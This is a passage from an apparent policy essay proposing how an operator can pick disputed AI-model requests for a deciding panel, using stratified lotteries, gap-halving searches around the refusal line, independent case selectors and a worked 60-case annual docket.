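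Often only the developer will know enough to rank the disputes. In one version of the method, the developer sorts them into groups of equal size and a lottery draws one from each. Every dispute has the same chance of selection however the developer sorts them, so the developer cannot shift the average result in its favour. Sorting by risk leaves the least to chance, so a cautious developer should prefer it. Cohen and colleagues support the method with proofs and simulations but have not tested it in a real court.

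### Filling the gap around the line

An operator can also search the record for gaps. For each topic, it finds the riskiest allowed request and the least risky refused one, then sends the deciding body a dispute roughly halfway between them. If the record has an allowed request at 20 and a refused one at 62, the next case is at 41. The public would allow it, so the case after that is halfway between 41 and 62.

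| Ruling | Request | Decision | Remaining gap | Reader's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 42 points | 41 |
| 1 | 41 | Allow | 21 points | 51.5 |
| 2 | 51.5 | Allow | 10.5 points | 56.8 |
| 3 | 56.8 | Allow | 5.3 points | 59.4 |
| 4 | 59.4 | Allow | 2.6 points | 60.7 |

Four rulings bring the line to within a point of the public's. A wrong refusal in the fourth ruling would put it at about 58, which would do little harm. A wrong refusal in the first would do the most harm, because the search would then stay between 20 and 41, which excludes the public's line. That mistake is also the least likely, because informed people rarely disagree about a request so far from the line.

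Real requests have no scores, so someone has to judge which dispute lies between two others. That is fairly easy when only one fact varies and much harder when several do.

### Who may choose, refuse and insist

In the earlier example of a nine-member panel, one new member shifted the line by 30 points because the same people chose and decided the cases. Paul Carrington and Roger Cramton proposed a separate "certiorari division", in which other federal judges would choose the Supreme Court's cases. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson objects that anyone who trusts the justices to decide cases should also trust them to choose cases. Epps and Ortman reply that the justices save their limited time for deciding cases, so they rely on shortcuts when choosing them.

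Mass litigation often separates choosing cases from deciding them, since the parties pick many of the cases and juries decide them. But the parties have a strong interest in the outcome, so this separation does not make their picks representative. A repository therefore needs people with no stake in the result to choose its cases, such as a small group of citizens who serve for one year and never sit on the deciding panel. They would still have opinions, but less opportunity to turn them into precedent.

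Publishing declined cases, with the reasons for declining them, would let others notice what the people choosing had missed. The Supreme Court almost never explains a refusal, but an individual justice sometimes publishes a dissent. Justice Antonin Scalia did so in 2009, when the Court declined a case about officials' honest service, criticising how broadly the lower courts had read the law. Several months later, the Court agreed to hear the cases that led to its narrower reading in 2010. This is only one example, and Scalia had unusual influence, but it shows how a published objection can draw attention to a neglected question.

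A repository's explanations can be much shorter. If staff spend one minute on each of 8,000 declined disputes a year, recording its type and choosing a reason from a list, the work takes about 133 hours. The reasons must be more specific than "not suitable." For example, "another ruling covers this request" lets a reader check the earlier ruling. The operator also has to remove personal details before publishing.

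The strongest check on the people who choose cases is to let someone else require them to hear one. Until 1988, the Supreme Court had to hear certain appeals, including those in which a federal court had held a statute unconstitutional. When the justices had too many appeals, they sometimes disposed of them without comment, even though the law was unclear. A federal statute still lets appeals courts refer cases to the Supreme Court through a procedure called certification, and the legal scholar Amanda Tyler has argued for reviving it.

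The history suggests that a repository should limit how many cases organisations can force it to take, so that each gets proper attention. A limit also makes it harder for an organisation to steer the record. If it can insist on only one case a year, it can still expose a neglected problem, but it cannot easily decide by itself where a line is drawn.

### A docket of 60 cases a year

Suppose a deciding body can hear 60 disputes a year, slightly fewer than the Oversight Board decided in 2024. The operator has a list of 8,000 disputes, taken from a random sample of usage logs. Raters have flagged 400 of them as probably hard, 100 in each of four topics. A lottery for all 60 places would select about three of the flagged disputes, so the operator divides the places instead.

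| Places | Where the disputes come from | How the operator fills the places |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The 7,600 disputes that raters did not flag | By lot |
| 16 | The 400 flagged disputes | Four from each topic, by lot from groups sorted by risk |
| 12 | The widest gaps around the line | Four rulings in each of three topics |
| 6 | Outside organisations | One case each |
| 6 | The deciding body's own choice | With published reasons |

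Twenty places go to ordinary disputes, the ones the raters did not flag as hard. These show which facts matter in everyday requests and reveal problems that nobody was looking for. A kind of dispute that made up a tenth of this group would be absent about 35 per cent of the time with ten places, and about 12 per cent of the time with 20. As in the audit, these cases also serve as a check on the raters' work. Each represents 380 disputes, so if two of the 20 divide the panel closely, the raters may have missed roughly 760 hard ones.

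The developer chooses sixteen hard disputes by lottery, four from each topic. In each topic, it sorts the 100 flagged disputes into four groups of 25, from least to most risky, and draws one from each group. This spreads the cases across the range of risk and gives every flagged dispute a one in 25 chance of being chosen.

The operator can use these 36 cases to estimate how common refusals should be. If the panel refuses six of the 20 ordinary requests and eight of the 16 hard ones, refusals make up 39 per cent of the 36 cases. Weighting each ordinary case by 380 and each hard case by 25 gives an estimate of 31 per cent for all 8,000 disputes. The operator should leave the other 24 cases out of this calculation because their chances of selection are unknown.

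The operator reserves 12 cases to fill gaps. Four rulings can shrink a gap of 42 points to less than three, so 12 cases are enough for the three topics with the widest gaps. The operator uses real disputes where possible and labels any it has to write. The panel should be larger for these cases, since many will be close.

Six places go to outside organisations. Groups that work with carers or stalking victims, for example, can bring situations that appear in neither complaints nor logs. If more than six organisations apply, the operator chooses among them by lot. No two may use their places on the same topic in one year.

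Six places go to the deciding body, whose members may see that one ruling would settle hundreds of disputes, as the Oversight Board did with the word "shaheed". Even six cases on one topic could shift where the record draws a line, so the operator should check the gaps again after these rulings and use some of the next year's 12 places to correct any lopsided result.

The people who run the draws do not sit on the panel or tell its members how a case reached them, which makes it harder for the panel to rush the lottery cases. Every selected dispute gets a ruling, even if the developer has already changed the assistant. Once the gaps are small, the operator can use some of the 12 places to have new panels decide old precedents again, in case the public has changed its mind.
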